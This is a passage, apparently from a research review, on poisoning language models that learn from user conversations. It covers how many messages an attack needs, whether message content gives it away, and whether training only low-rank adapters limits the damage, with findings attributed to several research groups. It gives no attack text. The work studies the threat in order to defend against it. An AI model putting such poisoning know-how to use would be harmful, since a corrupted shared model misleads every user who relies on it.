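The query budget hardly limits an attack within a session, since 12 messages is a normal length for a conversation, but the content of the messages reveals the attack. No experiment described here shows how many messages an attacker would need to poison a model shared by all users.

Partial updates are still common, but they gave no clear protection against poisoning. In their poisoning experiments, Feng and colleagues and Khattar and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, and both groups found large changes in behaviour. Neither group repeated its attack with all the weights unfrozen, so it is unknown whether the adapters reduced the harm. Hu and colleagues found that an adapter preserved a model's general maths ability better than updating every weight, so adapters may limit accidental forgetting.
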